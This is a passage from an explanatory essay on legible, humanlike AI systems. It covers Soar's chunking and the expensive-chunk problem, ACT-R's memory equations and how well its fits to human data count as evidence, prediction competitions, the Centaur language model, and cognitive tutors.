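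The main reply to Cherniak is that engineers already manage very large programs with modules and automatic checks. Splitting the cabinet program into two subtasks supports this reply. If the program finishes choosing and placing parts before it deals with power, the fan fault disappears, and nobody has to think about the order of the rules. But suppose the 20-amp supply runs so hot that it needs a second fan, which draws more current. The choice of parts and the choice of supply now depend on each other, so the subtasks no longer separate cleanly. R1 had a real problem of this kind. It had to place all the circuit boards before it could check whether they fit acceptably into their boxes, so it tried the ideal sequence first and, if that failed, started again with a looser one.

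The disagreement is therefore about how much of a mind resembles the second cabinet. Cherniak relies on philosophers, chiefly W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, for the view that beliefs form a tightly connected web, but does not measure how tightly they are connected. Cherniak also says real people keep some beliefs in separate compartments, which helps contain mistakes. If there are many such compartments, modules could help a great deal.

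Cherniak accepts that small, cleanly separated parts would be manageable. His argument covers programs with the structure of a human mind, not every large program, and a program with a different, simpler structure might also produce the full range of human-level behavior. But because Cherniak argues that likeness to people makes a program unmanageable, the simpler alternative is little help to a project like Conjecture's, which is meant to make AI understandable by having it reason as people do.

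## 1983 to 1995: Soar and the rules it wrote for itself

Digital's engineers had to write and repair XCON's rules by hand. While XCON was growing, John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom were building Soar, an architecture that could write new rules from its own experience. Soar first ran in 1982. In *Soar*, Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) present the system as a partly finished architecture for general intelligence. They also meant it to support a theory of human psychology, but had not yet developed that side.

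### How Soar decides what to do

Soar treats every task as a search. A state describes a situation, an operator turns one state into another, and the goal is to reach a desired state. In the eight puzzle, for example, eight numbered tiles and one blank fill a three-by-three frame. Each state is an arrangement of the tiles, and each operator slides a tile into the blank.

The production systems described so far use conflict resolution to pick one rule to fire. Soar instead chooses between operators, using information supplied by its rules. On each decision cycle, all the rules that match fire in parallel. They can add to working memory but not delete from it. Their additions may allow more rules to match, so Soar repeats the process until nothing new fires.

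Some of the additions are preferences, which are statements about what to choose. A preference can mark an option as acceptable, rejected, best or worst, or rank it as better than, worse than or equal to another. A fixed procedure then combines the preferences and selects an operator.

The order of the rules on a list therefore doesn't matter. To make the subtraction program borrow first, a Soar programmer would have to write a rule that prefers borrowing. Laird and colleagues point out that programmers can add rules like this without considering the existing ones, although the preferences still interact when the fixed procedure combines them.

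Soar reaches an impasse if the preferences do not settle what to do. The 1987 version had four kinds:

- **Tie:** several options are acceptable, and no preference separates them.
- **Conflict:** preferences contradict each other, for example by ranking A above B and B above A.
- **No-change:** the cycle ends with every selection as it was, often because Soar has selected an operator but has no rules for carrying it out.
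- **Rejection:** a preference rejects the current choice, and no alternative remains.

Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) groups the impasses in current Soar into three kinds: no operator to consider, a tie or conflict between operators, and an operator that stays selected because Soar can't finish applying it.

Each impasse starts a subproblem, which Soar's builders first called a subgoal and now call a substate. The subproblem has its own state and operators, can use everything in the original problem, and may reach impasses of its own. It ends as soon as the original decision can go ahead. Laird gives the example of a robot deciding which of several blocks to move. If a person takes away all the blocks but one, there is no longer a tie, so the subproblem ends.

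Familiar methods can emerge from this arrangement without anyone programming them. If Soar can compare states and has a rule that prefers operators leading to better states, it will take the best available step each time, which is called hill climbing. Laird and colleagues consider this emergence an advantage. But no single rule describes hill climbing, so a person reading the rules one at a time would have to work out that together they produce it.

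### From an impasse to a learned rule

Soar's learning mechanism, chunking, turns the result of a subproblem into a new rule, so that Soar can avoid the same impasse next time. Here is an example from the 1987 paper:

```
Start      Goal
2 8 3      1 2 3
1 6 4      8 _ 4
7 _ 5      7 6 5
```

1. Soar can move the 6 down, the 5 left or the 7 right. No preference separates these moves, so there is a tie impasse and Soar starts a subproblem.
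2. In the subproblem, Soar selects an operator that evaluates moving the 6. It has no rule that gives the answer directly, which causes a no-change impasse and a second subproblem inside the first.
3. Soar tries the move on an imagined board. The 6 arrives in its goal position, so a rule gives the move a score of 1. A move that takes a tile out of its goal position would score −1, and any other move 0.
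4. The score ends the second subproblem, and chunking builds a rule from it.
5. Soar evaluates the other two moves, which both score −1, and then moves the 6.

Chunking works backward from the score to find the conditions for a new rule. The rule that produced the score compared the imagined board with the goal. The goal existed before the subproblem began, so it supplies conditions for the new rule. The imagined board was created during the subproblem, so Soar goes back to the rule that created it, which tested where the blank was and which tile was beside it. Those facts also existed beforehand, so they become conditions too. Soar then replaces the particular objects with variables.

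Soar named the new rule p0038. In the table, angle brackets mark variables, and an empty pair means "different from".

| Part of p0038 | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(goal <G2> ^operator <O4>)` | Soar has selected operator O4 in the subproblem. |
| `(operator <O4> ^name evaluate-object ^role operator` | O4 evaluates a possible operator. |
| `^superproblem-space <P1> ^superstate <S1>` | The original problem is P1, and its board is S1. |
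| `^superoperator <O1> ^evaluation <E1> ^desired <D1>)` | The possible operator is O1, its score will go in E1, and the goal is D1. |
| `(problem-space <P1> ^name eight-puzzle)` | The problem is the eight puzzle. |
| `(operator <O1> ^adjacent-cell <C1>)` | O1 would move the tile in cell C1. |
| `(state <S1> ^binding <B1> ^binding {<> <B1> <B2>})` | The board includes two different pairings of a tile with a cell, B1 and B2. |
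| `(binding <B1> ^tile <T1> ^cell <C2>)` | B1 puts T1 in cell C2. |
| `(tile <T1> ^name blank)` | T1 is the blank. |
| `(binding <B2> ^cell {<> <C2> <C1>} ^tile {<> <T1> <T2>})` | B2 puts another tile, T2, in cell C1. |
| `(cell <C2> ^cell <C1>)` | The two cells are next to each other. |
| `(desired <D1> ^binding <DB1>)` | The goal includes a pairing, DB1. |
| `(binding <DB1> ^cell <C2> ^tile <T2>)` | DB1 puts T2 in cell C2, where the blank is now. |
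| `--> (evaluation <E1> ^value 1)` | Then give the move a score of 1. |

The rule gives a score of 1 to a move that slides a tile into its goal position. It doesn't mention the number 6, because no rule in the subproblem tested the tile's number. It therefore works for any tile.

A person who knows how Soar stores the board can read p0038 and check it. The name is as uninformative as McDermott's G0034, but the words inside the rule come from rules that people wrote. The rule doesn't record the reasoning behind it. The score is also an imperfect guide, because solving the puzzle sometimes requires moving a tile out of its goal position. Laird and colleagues note that the learned rules inherit this flaw, but nothing in p0038 indicates it.

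*A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition* (Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom, 1996) gives a baseball example in which a rule's missing history matters more. A simulated pitcher can't choose between a curve ball and a fast ball. In the resulting subproblem, the pitcher remembers a windy day when a left-handed batter hit a fast ball for a home run, and so prefers the curve. Soar then learns a rule to prefer the curve whenever it is windy, the batter is left-handed and both pitches are options. The rule is easy to understand, but it doesn't record that it is based on a single home run.

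### Puzzles and computer orders

By 1987 Soar had worked on 13 small puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, as well as some routine tasks and partial copies of existing AI programs. On one eight-puzzle problem it examined 20 states without learning. With learning on, it examined 15, because rules it learned from the early moves helped with later ones, and on a rerun it examined 10. Practice on a different eight-puzzle problem reduced the count on the first problem from 20 to 16, so some of the learning transferred.

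The largest test was R1-Soar, which rebuilt part of R1, Digital's configuration program. It covered about 16% of what R1 did at first and about 25% later, including R1's most complicated job, fitting circuit boards into the machine. The base version had 232 rules, none of which gave advice specific to configuration about which operator to choose. The researchers ran one small order with different amounts of hand-written advice:

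| Advice rules written by hand | Decisions without learning | Decisions while learning | Rules learned | Decisions on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,731 | 485 | 59 | 7 |
| 2 | 243 | 111 | 14 | 7 |
| 10 | 150 | 90 | 12 | 7 |

The drop from 1,731 decisions to 7 came from rerunning the same order, so the 485 decisions on an order Soar had not practiced are better evidence. But with ten hand-written rules, Soar needed only 150 decisions and no learning. Laird and colleagues explain that the learned rules were more specific than the hand-written ones, so Soar needed more of them to get the same effect.

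They then gave the larger version 15 typical orders. It began with 314 rules and needed 1,583 decisions to process them all. A first round of learning added 83 rules and reduced the number of decisions to 812, and a second added 47 rules and reduced it to 261. These reductions are also for repeated orders. During the first round, when Soar was seeing each order for the first time, learning saved an average of 14%, mostly within a single order. The second round only stored more answers to the same 15 orders.

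Even without learning, the larger version took only about 1.5 times as long as R1, adjusted for the speed of the underlying software. That made it nearly competitive with R1 on the quarter of the job it covered. But R1-Soar took its knowledge from R1's rules, so Digital and Carnegie Mellon had already done the hard work of getting that knowledge from experts.

The builders' description of a task also affected how much Soar could learn from it. In another experiment, Soar learned sequences of moves that solve the eight puzzle from any starting position. It needed 112 rules when its builders described the board as a plain grid of numbers, but only 61 when they described how the tiles related to each other and to their goal positions. Chalmers and colleagues' objection to hand-prepared inputs therefore applies here too, because a person had already picked out the relationships that mattered.

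None of this shows that Soar learned as people do. Its learning mechanism is named after chunking in human memory, and an earlier version of the mechanism reproduced the typical curve of how people speed up with practice. But Soar can use a rule after learning it just once. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) reports that researchers who wanted to model human skill learning closely had to change Soar's architecture so that it learned a rule several times before using it.

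### Learned rules that slow Soar down

Learned rules can reduce the number of decisions Soar makes without reducing its computing time, because Soar has to match each rule against working memory whether or not the rule turns out to be useful. Steven Minton, who studied another learning program, PRODIGY, called this the utility problem. In Minton's account, a rule is worth keeping only if the time it saves, multiplied by how often it applies, exceeds the time spent matching it. Kim and Rosenbloom, in *A Transformational Analysis of Expensive Chunks*, describe the problem as a program taking longer after learning than before.

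Soar can slow down because it has a large number of rules or because a single rule is very slow to match. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) studied the second cause in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*.

Suppose a program has to get from a house to a station, and three one-way roads leave every junction. It has good advice about which road to take, so it reaches the station in ten steps. Chunking normally leaves such advice out of the learned rule, on the assumption that advice affects only how quickly the program finds an answer. Under the learned rule, therefore, there is a route if a road leads from the house to a second place, another from there to a third, and so on for ten roads, ending at the station.

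The matcher searches for every way to satisfy these conditions. It may have to consider 3 roads at the first step, 9 two-road routes at the second, and 59,049 ten-road routes by the tenth. The work grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Soar cannot use advice to guide the matcher, because matching is a fixed process that always runs to completion.

Tambe and colleagues measured eight tasks:

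| Task | Rules learned | Reduction in rule actions | Change in total matching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight puzzle | 11 | 6.5 times fewer | about the same |
| Two queens | 3 | 5.2 times fewer | 3.1 times slower |
| Grid | 14 | 13.5 times fewer | 1.2 times slower |
| Magic square | 5 | 6.6 times fewer | 4 times slower |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6 times fewer | 10.3 times faster |
| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 6.2 times fewer | 5.2 times faster |
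| Water jug | 11 | 9.1 times fewer | 5.2 times faster |
| Farmer | 14 | 11.1 times fewer | 5 times faster |

In the magic square task, five learned rules made each action take about 25 times as long. Problems this severe were rare. Among several dozen tasks in Soar's history, the researchers found slow rules only in the first four listed in the table. But nobody could guarantee that learning would make a new task faster.

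They solved this by restricting what programmers could write. Each attribute of an object could have only one value, so a junction could no longer have three roads under "connected to", but it could have one each under "north", "east" and "south". Each condition then has at most one match, and the work of matching a rule grows only in proportion to its number of conditions. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* points out that this limits the work for hand-written rules as well as learned ones. But the rules also become more specific. A rule for going north and then east doesn't cover going east and then north, so Soar needs more rules.

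Robert Doorenbos worked on the other cause, the number of rules, in his 1995 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon. Soar's matcher used Rete, which stores partial matches so that it doesn't have to start again on every cycle. But Rete still spends time on rules that can't fire because one of their conditions has no match. Doorenbos's version, Rete/UL, temporarily disconnects parts of those rules. Test programs that had each learned more than 100,000 rules slowed down far less with Rete/UL than with standard Rete.

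That is about 16 times as many rules as XCON had in 1987. A computer could match them all quickly, but a person who spent one minute on each would need more than 200 eight-hour days to read them once, without considering how they interact. Soar's later methods include deleting rarely used rules to limit the total, according to *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016).

### What chunking can't learn, and what it gets wrong

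Chunking mostly lets Soar do faster what it could already work out. If Soar's rules about a task are false or incomplete, the rules it derives from them will be too. Soar can still acquire new knowledge, but that knowledge has to come from something other than chunking. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* describes a 1995 Soar program that got new knowledge from a person's instructions, such as "Move to the yellow table", and used chunking to turn them into general rules. It could then start a task partway through, or respond when another robot took its block. In *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)*, Rosenbloom found another way for Soar to learn new things, by giving it possible claims that it did not yet believe and letting examples increase its belief in them.

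Learned rules can also be over-general, meaning they apply in situations where the original reasoning would not have happened. Suppose a household robot has one operator that searches a room and another that concludes the keys are lost. The builder marks the second operator as worst, so Soar selects it only after trying every room. The robot searches the whole house, finds nothing and concludes that the keys are lost. Chunking traces this conclusion back to an operator whose only condition was that somebody had asked for the keys. With the learned rule, the robot therefore concludes that the keys are lost whenever anyone asks for them.

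Each of the original rules was reasonable. As with SUBTRACT and BORROW, the fault came from a condition that nobody had written down. Here the "worst" preference supplied that condition, and chunking ignored the preference. This caused practical problems in R1-Soar, where over-general rules sometimes sent the search in the wrong direction and Soar took time to recover. In 1987 Laird and colleagues listed recovery from over-general learning among the major abilities Soar still lacked. Chunking only added rules and never corrected them. Soar couldn't examine its own rules, although its programmers could.

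### Fewer rules, with their history attached

Soar 9.6 has a redesigned chunking mechanism, which Laird credits to Mazin Assanie's 2022 work. The older version recorded only the values that matched during a subproblem. The new one also records the variables and restrictions in the rules that matched them, such as a requirement that one digit be smaller than another. This lets it distinguish essential values from those that could have been different.

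*Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the Soar manual, compares the two versions on the same arithmetic program. The older version learned 1,263 rules and the newer one 8. One of the old rules writes 3 in a column with 0 over 7 when the next two top digits to the left are 0 and 5, as in 500 − 137. Its replacement covers any column that has to borrow from a neighbor whose top digit is 0. The old rule is easier to check because it involves particular digits, but a careful reader would have had to check more than a thousand like it.

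The manual defines a learned rule as correct if it gives the same results as the original reasoning. Without such a rule, Soar would reach the impasse again and work out the same answer. A rule can meet this standard and still be wrong about the world. Laird writes that the new design ensures correctness in this sense, but the manual makes an exception for programs like the key-finding robot, in which preferences affect the result and not just the speed of the search. Programmers can tell chunking to include the relevant preferences, which makes the rules more specific. Both this option and chunking itself are off by default.

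The new version also has commands that explain and visualize a learned rule. A diagram shows each rule that fired in the subproblem as a box, with arrows to the rules that used its results. In the robot example, a person could follow the arrows back from the false report and find no condition about searching the rooms. In the pitcher example, they could find the remembered home run. The diagram can't go further back than the rules and facts that Soar started with. If a medical program learned a new rule from MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, the diagram would lead back to the age limit of 8, but not to the reason for it, which is that the drug damages children's teeth.

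## ACT-R from 1993, and what a good fit to human data proves

Soar's builders put problem solving first and left most of the comparison with people for later. John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon, had the opposite priority when he introduced ACT-R in 1993 as a theory of the human mind in the form of a production system. Psychologists have judged it mainly by how closely its models match people's timing and mistakes.

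A close match between people's behavior and a program made of readable rules does not by itself prove that people think in the way the rules describe. But the argument from precedent depends on people thinking in something like that way, because its premise is that the older legible systems reasoned as people do.

### One item per buffer, one rule per cycle

In 2004, Anderson, Bothell and colleagues described ACT-R 5.0 in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*. It divides the mind into separate modules for identifying objects in view, moving the hands, retrieving declarative facts from memory, and keeping track of the current goal. Each module puts its results in a buffer that holds a single item, and the production rules can read only the buffers. This limit is meant to reflect how people are aware only of what they have just recalled, not of everything in their memory.

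Suppose a model's goal is to add 8 and 4. A rule matches this goal and sends the memory module a request for a fact about 8 and 4. The module puts "8 + 4 = 12" in its buffer. A second rule matches that fact and sends the hand module a command to type 12. Only one rule fires per cycle, and each cycle takes about 50 milliseconds of simulated time, so the model predicts a response time of about 100 milliseconds for the two rules plus the time for recall and typing. If several rules match, ACT-R chooses among them using learned estimates of how useful each one is.

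ACT-R also learns new rules by merging two that fire one after the other. In one example, a person has to memorize a number for each word in a list. One rule starts a memory search for the number that goes with the word on the screen, and the next rule types it. After practice with "vanilla" and 7, ACT-R has a single rule that types 7 when it reads "vanilla", without searching memory. Unlike Soar, ACT-R has to recreate the same rule repeatedly before it is likely to use it instead of the old ones.

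Chalmers and colleagues' complaint about prepared inputs applies to ACT-R's visual module, which models where attention goes and how long it takes to get there, but not how light on the retina becomes an object. A person therefore has to supply the objects.

### How long it takes to remember something

ACT-R gives each declarative fact a number called its activation, A, which determines how likely the model is to recall the fact and how quickly:

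```
A = B + context + noise
B = ln(t1^-0.5 + t2^-0.5 + ... + tn^-0.5)
recall time = F × e^-A
```

Here t1, t2 and so on are the times in seconds since each past use of the fact, and F is a constant that converts activation into seconds. Every use adds something to B, and its contribution fades with time. If the context and noise are left out, the exponential cancels the logarithm, so the recall time is just F divided by the sum in the brackets. With F set to 1 second:

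| Past uses of the fact | Sum | B | Recall time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 25 and 100 seconds ago | 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8 | −0.22 | 1.25 seconds |
| 4 seconds ago only | 0.5 | −0.69 | 2 seconds |
| 100 seconds ago only | 0.1 | −2.30 | 10 seconds |

In practice the model might never recall the last of these, because it fails to retrieve a fact whose activation is below a threshold. The noise makes retrieval a matter of chance.

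The context term raises the activation of facts connected with the current goal. If the goal mentions a hippie, every fact about hippies gets a boost, but the more such facts there are, the smaller the boost. If the context added 1 to the activation of the first fact in the table, recall would take 0.46 seconds instead of 1.25.

The formula for B has an empirical basis. Anderson and Lael Schooler had studied how well an item's past occurrences predict that somebody will need it again, and found that the odds follow the same pattern as the formula. On this view, forgetting is a sensible way to keep the facts most likely to be needed easy to recall.

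The activation numbers make ACT-R less legible than a pure rule system. A trace shows that the model recalled one fact and not another, but there is no rule a reader can look up to find out why. The recall depends on numbers computed from the complete history of both facts and a random draw. A person with the full record could recompute them.

### Ten days of sentences about hippies

One of the best-known fits comes from an experiment by Peter Pirolli and Anderson. Participants memorized sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" and practiced recognizing the same set for ten days. Each person and each place appeared in either one sentence or three. Participants were slower to recognize a sentence if its person or place also appeared in others, and they got faster with practice.

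Anderson and colleagues fitted these times with two free parameters: F, which came out at 890 milliseconds, and a fixed 597 milliseconds for reading the sentence and pressing a key. The model's times correlated with people's times at .986.

Some of this match does not depend on the two free parameters. In the model, each of the three main words ("hippie", "in" and "park") supplies a third of the context, so the recall part of the response takes 1.44 times as long (the cube root of 3) if one of the two nouns appears in three sentences, and 2.08 times as long if both do. Four times as much practice halves that time. A sentence with both nouns in three sentences should therefore need a little over four times as much practice to be recalled as fast as an easy sentence was at first. By the end of the experiment, people did recognize the hardest sentences faster than they had at first recognized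 the easiest. Changing F or the fixed time only stretches or shifts the whole set of predictions, so the correlation stays the same.

Still, the correlation of .986 is less impressive than it sounds. The decay of 0.5 and the equal thirds came from earlier modeling. Anderson had reported the slowdown from extra sentences in 1974, so whoever designed the equations already knew about it. And practice curves nearly always fall steeply and then flatten, so many other formulas with that shape would also correlate highly with the data. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that most tests of models in psychology, including this one, are "postdiction".

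### Why a fit can mean so little

Allen Newell raised a related problem twenty years before ACT-R. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973), he complained that psychologists kept running experiments to decide between pairs of opposing ideas, but the answers never added up to a theory. People can use very different methods on the same task, so a theorist who doesn't have to commit to a method can find one afterwards that explains almost any result. Newell wanted complete programs that performed whole tasks, preferably one program for many tasks. ACT-R and Soar are both attempts to build such a program.

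A complete program leaves another problem, which Anderson himself described in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978). People take longer to recognize a letter the further it is rotated. One explanation is that they turn a picture in their heads, but a program could produce the same delays by storing the letter as a list of statements about its lines and updating the list a few degrees at a time. Anderson argued that when two theories store information differently, a theorist can usually adjust the processes in one until it predicts the same behavior as the other. *A framework for building cognitive process models* calls this model mimicry and suggests preferring the model whose steps agree better with what psychologists know about people's abilities from other research.

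*How persuasive is a good fit?* (Roberts and Pashler, 2000) is the best-known attack on relying on good fits to support a theory. If a psychologist measures recall times of 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1 seconds on three days, a formula with three adjustable numbers can match them perfectly. It could have matched any other three times too, so the perfect match is no reason to believe it. Roberts and Pashler say that before a fit can count as evidence, a reader needs to know which outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data exclude those outcomes, and whether they were ever likely. They say they know of no theory supported mainly by good fits that led to demonstrable progress.

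Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe replied in *Theory Development Should Begin (But Not End) with Good Empirical Fits* (2002) that a theory should start with a good fit. A theory that can't match the existing data even after tuning is in trouble, and a researcher may as well find this out before designing a harder test. This seems right, but they concede most of what Roberts and Pashler wanted, because on their view a good fit is a reason to keep working on a theory and not a reason to believe it. Vanpaemel (2020) argues in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior* that a test is strong only if it was plausible that the theory would fail.

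ACT-R's memory equations meet this requirement fairly well. Once the decay is fixed, they rule out many possible results. For example, under them, if two facts are recalled in the same context and the noise averages out, a person can't take longer to recall the one they have used more often and more recently.

A modeler writes ACT-R's rules for each task and can write different ones if the match to human data is poor. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the facts and rules in a model are a kind of free parameter that researchers don't usually count. This is a problem for the argument from precedent, because the rules are the readable part of ACT-R but have the weakest evidence behind them. The strongest evidence is for a few equations about memory.

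### Taking away the modeler's freedom

Anderson and colleagues tried to remove some of this freedom by having ACT-R get its rules from instructions. Sixteen people learned a radar game based on the work of an air-warfare coordinator on a US Navy ship. They had to identify aircraft on a screen and enter their answers with function keys. The model got 13 instructions in simplified English and general rules for following instructions, and it built its own rules for the game as it practiced. The researchers estimated two parameters from the data and took the rest from earlier work.

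People improved from 12.1 correct identifications out of 32 in the first six-minute session to 30.4 in the last, and the model sped up at about the same rate. The trace shows where the time went. At first the model took 1.74 seconds between the last two keys. A failed attempt to retrieve the menu position of "save" from memory took 0.37 seconds of this, and searching the menu for it took much of the rest. By the end the model took 0.3 seconds, which is as fast as the simulated fingers could move. This is excellent step legibility, and a curve fitted to the same times probably couldn't provide such an account.

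The researchers also tracked people's eyes, and 51% of their eye movements went to places with no useful information or off the screen. The model made no such movements, so the researchers compared only the useful glances, which matched well. The model therefore reproduced how quickly people worked and roughly how they divided their useful attention, but it left out about half of their eye movements.

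A separate experiment tested ACT-R against brain scans of people learning an invented form of algebra over five days. Activity in a region that Anderson and colleagues associate with ACT-R's memory buffer declined with practice, as predicted. But they had also proposed that the basal ganglia, a structure deep in the brain, carries out the production rules. This structure became more active during the task on day 1 but not on day 5, although the model fires rules at a nearly constant rate on both days. They suggested that the extra activity might come from learning new rules, but said they did not yet have a theory of it.

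Other modelers have responded to Roberts and Pashler by publishing the versions of their models that failed. *Covert-attention shifting superseded*, which models visual search in an architecture called EPIC, adds one mechanism or strategy at a time and shows how badly the model does without it. This answers the charge that a model with enough adjustable parts would fit anything, but it can't show that no rival architecture would do as well. Popov (2023) proposes a much stricter standard, which no architecture comes close to meeting. Under that standard, a theory of memory should convince psychologists only when it makes exact predictions for individual people in any new memory task, without refitting.

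### Four architectures and one air traffic control task

Modelers who choose the task, collect the data and write the rules can fool themselves in many ways. The US Air Force paid for a comparison that separated these jobs, which Gluck and Pew describe in *The AMBR Model Comparison Project*. In each round, a team at BBN Technologies chose a kind of behavior that was hard to model and collected data from people. Other teams then built models in different architectures, and the moderators compared the models with the data.

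The first round used a simplified version of air traffic control, in which people had to do several tasks at once. Four teams took part, using ACT-R, COGNET/iGEN, D-COG and a combination of EPIC and Soar. In a later round, people had to learn by trial and error which aircraft's requests to grant, then took a transfer test that included aircraft they had not seen before.

Some of the architectures had no way to learn categories before this round, so their teams added one. All of the teams could make their models match the learning data reasonably well. The models did much worse at predicting the transfer results, until their builders saw those results and revised them. Roberts and Pashler would have expected something close to this. The teams' ability to add a new kind of learning when a task required it also suggests that an architecture constrains its models less than its name implies.

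### An ACT-R model wins with the loosest fit

The clearest test of prediction was a tournament whose entrants had to commit to their predictions in advance. *A Choice Prediction Competition* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2010) reports three contests about gambling choices. In one of them, students in Israel chose between two unmarked buttons 100 times and saw what they had won or lost after each press. One button always gave the same amount, and the other was a gamble. In one problem, the safe button always lost 4.6 sheqels, while the risky one won 2 sheqels a tenth of the time and otherwise lost 5.7. Students pressed the risky button 11% of the time.

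The organizers published the results of 60 such problems, along with some models of their own that entrants could try to beat. Entrants then submitted programs with every parameter fixed. The organizers scored them on 60 new problems with different students. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual share of risky choices:

| Model | Error on published problems | Error on new problems | Equivalent number of participants |
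|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R entry (winner) | 0.0094 | 0.0075 | 32.5 |
| Two-stage sampler (second) | 0.0065 | 0.0084 | 24.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with inertia (third) | 0.0080 | 0.0084 | 24.7 |
| Organizers' best model | 0.0075 | 0.0066 | 47.2 |

The last column is the size of the experiment a researcher would have to run on a new problem to predict it as accurately as the model does. A program that always predicted 50% would score 6.75. The ACT-R entry was typically wrong by about 9 percentage points.

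Of the top three entries, the winner had the worst fit to the published data but made the best predictions on new problems. The runner-up had the best fit, but its predictions were no better than the third entry's.

The ACT-R entry, by Terrence Stewart, Robert West and Christian Lebiere, stored each press and its payoff as a declarative fact. Before each new choice, it recalled the payoffs from earlier times when its previous two choices had been the same. It averaged them, giving more weight to facts with higher activation, and pressed the button with the better average. The team adjusted two parameters, but the adjusted values were so close to ACT-R's usual ones that an untuned model would have predicted almost the same choices. This is good evidence for the memory equations, but it barely tests the production rules, which had little effect on the model's choices.

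The organizers' own model, which didn't use ACT-R, did better still. In that model, people remember the latest result from each button and a few earlier ones picked at random. Erev and colleagues regard the two models as versions of the same idea, that people rely on a few past experiences. The tournament supports that idea, but its results can't show which version describes how people actually decide.

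In another of the contests, students read the odds and payoffs and chose once. The winning entry was a logistic regression, which adds up the payoffs and probabilities with fixed weights and converts the total into a predicted share of risky choices. Its predictions were as accurate as those from an experiment with 56 people. Harvard students' intuitive predictions of the same choices were typically less accurate than those from an experiment with two people. People presumably don't compute a regression when they choose, so this model predicted their choices well without reasoning as they do. On the button-pressing task, the best models of choices from written odds did worse than always predicting 50%.

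### Centaur

A far larger learned model now supports the same point. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on people's choices in psychology experiments. The version published in Nature, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), reports that the training data covered more than 60,000 people, 10 million choices and 160 experiments, all written in ordinary language. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also generalized to new cover stories, altered tasks and some entirely new subject areas.

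This is a better test than most ACT-R models have faced, since it covers many tasks and uses people who weren't in the model's training data. But it doesn't show that Centaur thinks like a person, although Helmholtz Munich titled its press release *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues found that Centaur could recall as many as 256 digits in a memory test, while people manage about seven. ACT-R models forget because their equations make them, but nothing in a language model's design imposes a human limit on memory.

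Other critics examined how Centaur makes its predictions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the task instructions with an order to choose option A. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur tended to keep making the choices that people had made under the original instructions. This suggests it had learned patterns in the data that don't depend on understanding the task. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Namazova and colleagues distinguish predicting a person's next choice from behaving like a person. Centaur's input normally includes everything the person has done so far, which helps a great deal because people who have just pressed a button several times often press it again. When Centaur generates a whole series of choices by itself, its behavior differs systematically from people's.

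These criticisms don't undo the result on prediction. A learned model can beat cognitive models at predicting people's choices while lacking one of the best-established limits on human thought. So when a system makes choices similar to people's, that is poor evidence that it makes them in a similar way, whether the system is Centaur or a set of rules.

The Nature paper also describes using Centaur to improve a legible model. People had to choose between two products that several experts had rated, knowing that some experts were more reliable than others. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, generated an explanation in which people switched between counting the favorable ratings and following the most reliable expert. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this explanation did not. In many of them, people had picked the product with fewer favorable ratings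 because a more reliable expert liked it, so the researchers replaced the strict switch with a weighted average of the two strategies. The new model is short enough to read, and on this task it predicted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

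## Cognitive tutors in schools, 1985 to 2026

John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon also tested its production rules by teaching with them. In 1983 the group began building cognitive tutors, programs that follow a student through problems in algebra, geometry or programming and give feedback on each step. Each tutor contains rules that work through the problems as students do, including rules that reproduce some of their mistakes. If the rules described students badly, the feedback ought to confuse students.

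Ordinary software solves school algebra faster than any model of a student, but a tutor also has to recognize different correct routes to an answer and common mistakes. Cognitive tutors are therefore one of the few cases in which a readable program could be useful because it was humanlike.

### Following a student through an equation

The tutors use their rules for model tracing, which Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000) describe in *Modeling Student Knowledge*. When a student takes a step, the tutor finds every rule that applies to the student's current goal and computes the result of each. If one of the results matches the student's step, the tutor accepts the step and treats the student as having used that rule.

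Some tutors also have "buggy" rules, which reproduce common mistakes and come with a message about what went wrong. Here is an invented example in which a student has to solve 2x + 6 = 14:

| Student writes | Rule that would produce it | Tutor's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2x = 8 | Subtract the constant from both sides | Accepts the step |
| x + 3 = 7 | Divide every term by the number in front of x | Accepts the step |
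| 2x = 20 | Buggy: move the constant across without changing its sign | Flags the step and tells the student to subtract 6 from both sides |
| 2x = 9 | None | Flags the step without comment |

*Intelligent Tutoring Goes To School in the Big City* (Koedinger, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) describes PAT, an algebra tutor with buggy rules that cover mistakes such as wrong signs in equation solving. When a stuck student asks for help, PAT finds a rule that would make progress and gives a hint based on it. If the student keeps asking, the hints become more specific.

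This applies step legibility to a person, but the tutor's only evidence is what the student enters. A student who copied 2x = 8 from a neighbor would get credit for knowing how to subtract a constant.

The builders also had to restrict what students could do. Matching a person's actions to a plan is computationally very hard in general, because so many plans could explain the same actions. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) reports that the early tutors handled this by making students correct each mistake before going on. If a step was ambiguous, students chose what they were trying to do from a menu.

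The builders wrote down by hand what a student should have understood from the text of each problem, since the tutors did not read the text themselves. Anderson and colleagues admit that it was hard to keep part of the solution out of that description.

### Estimating what the student knows

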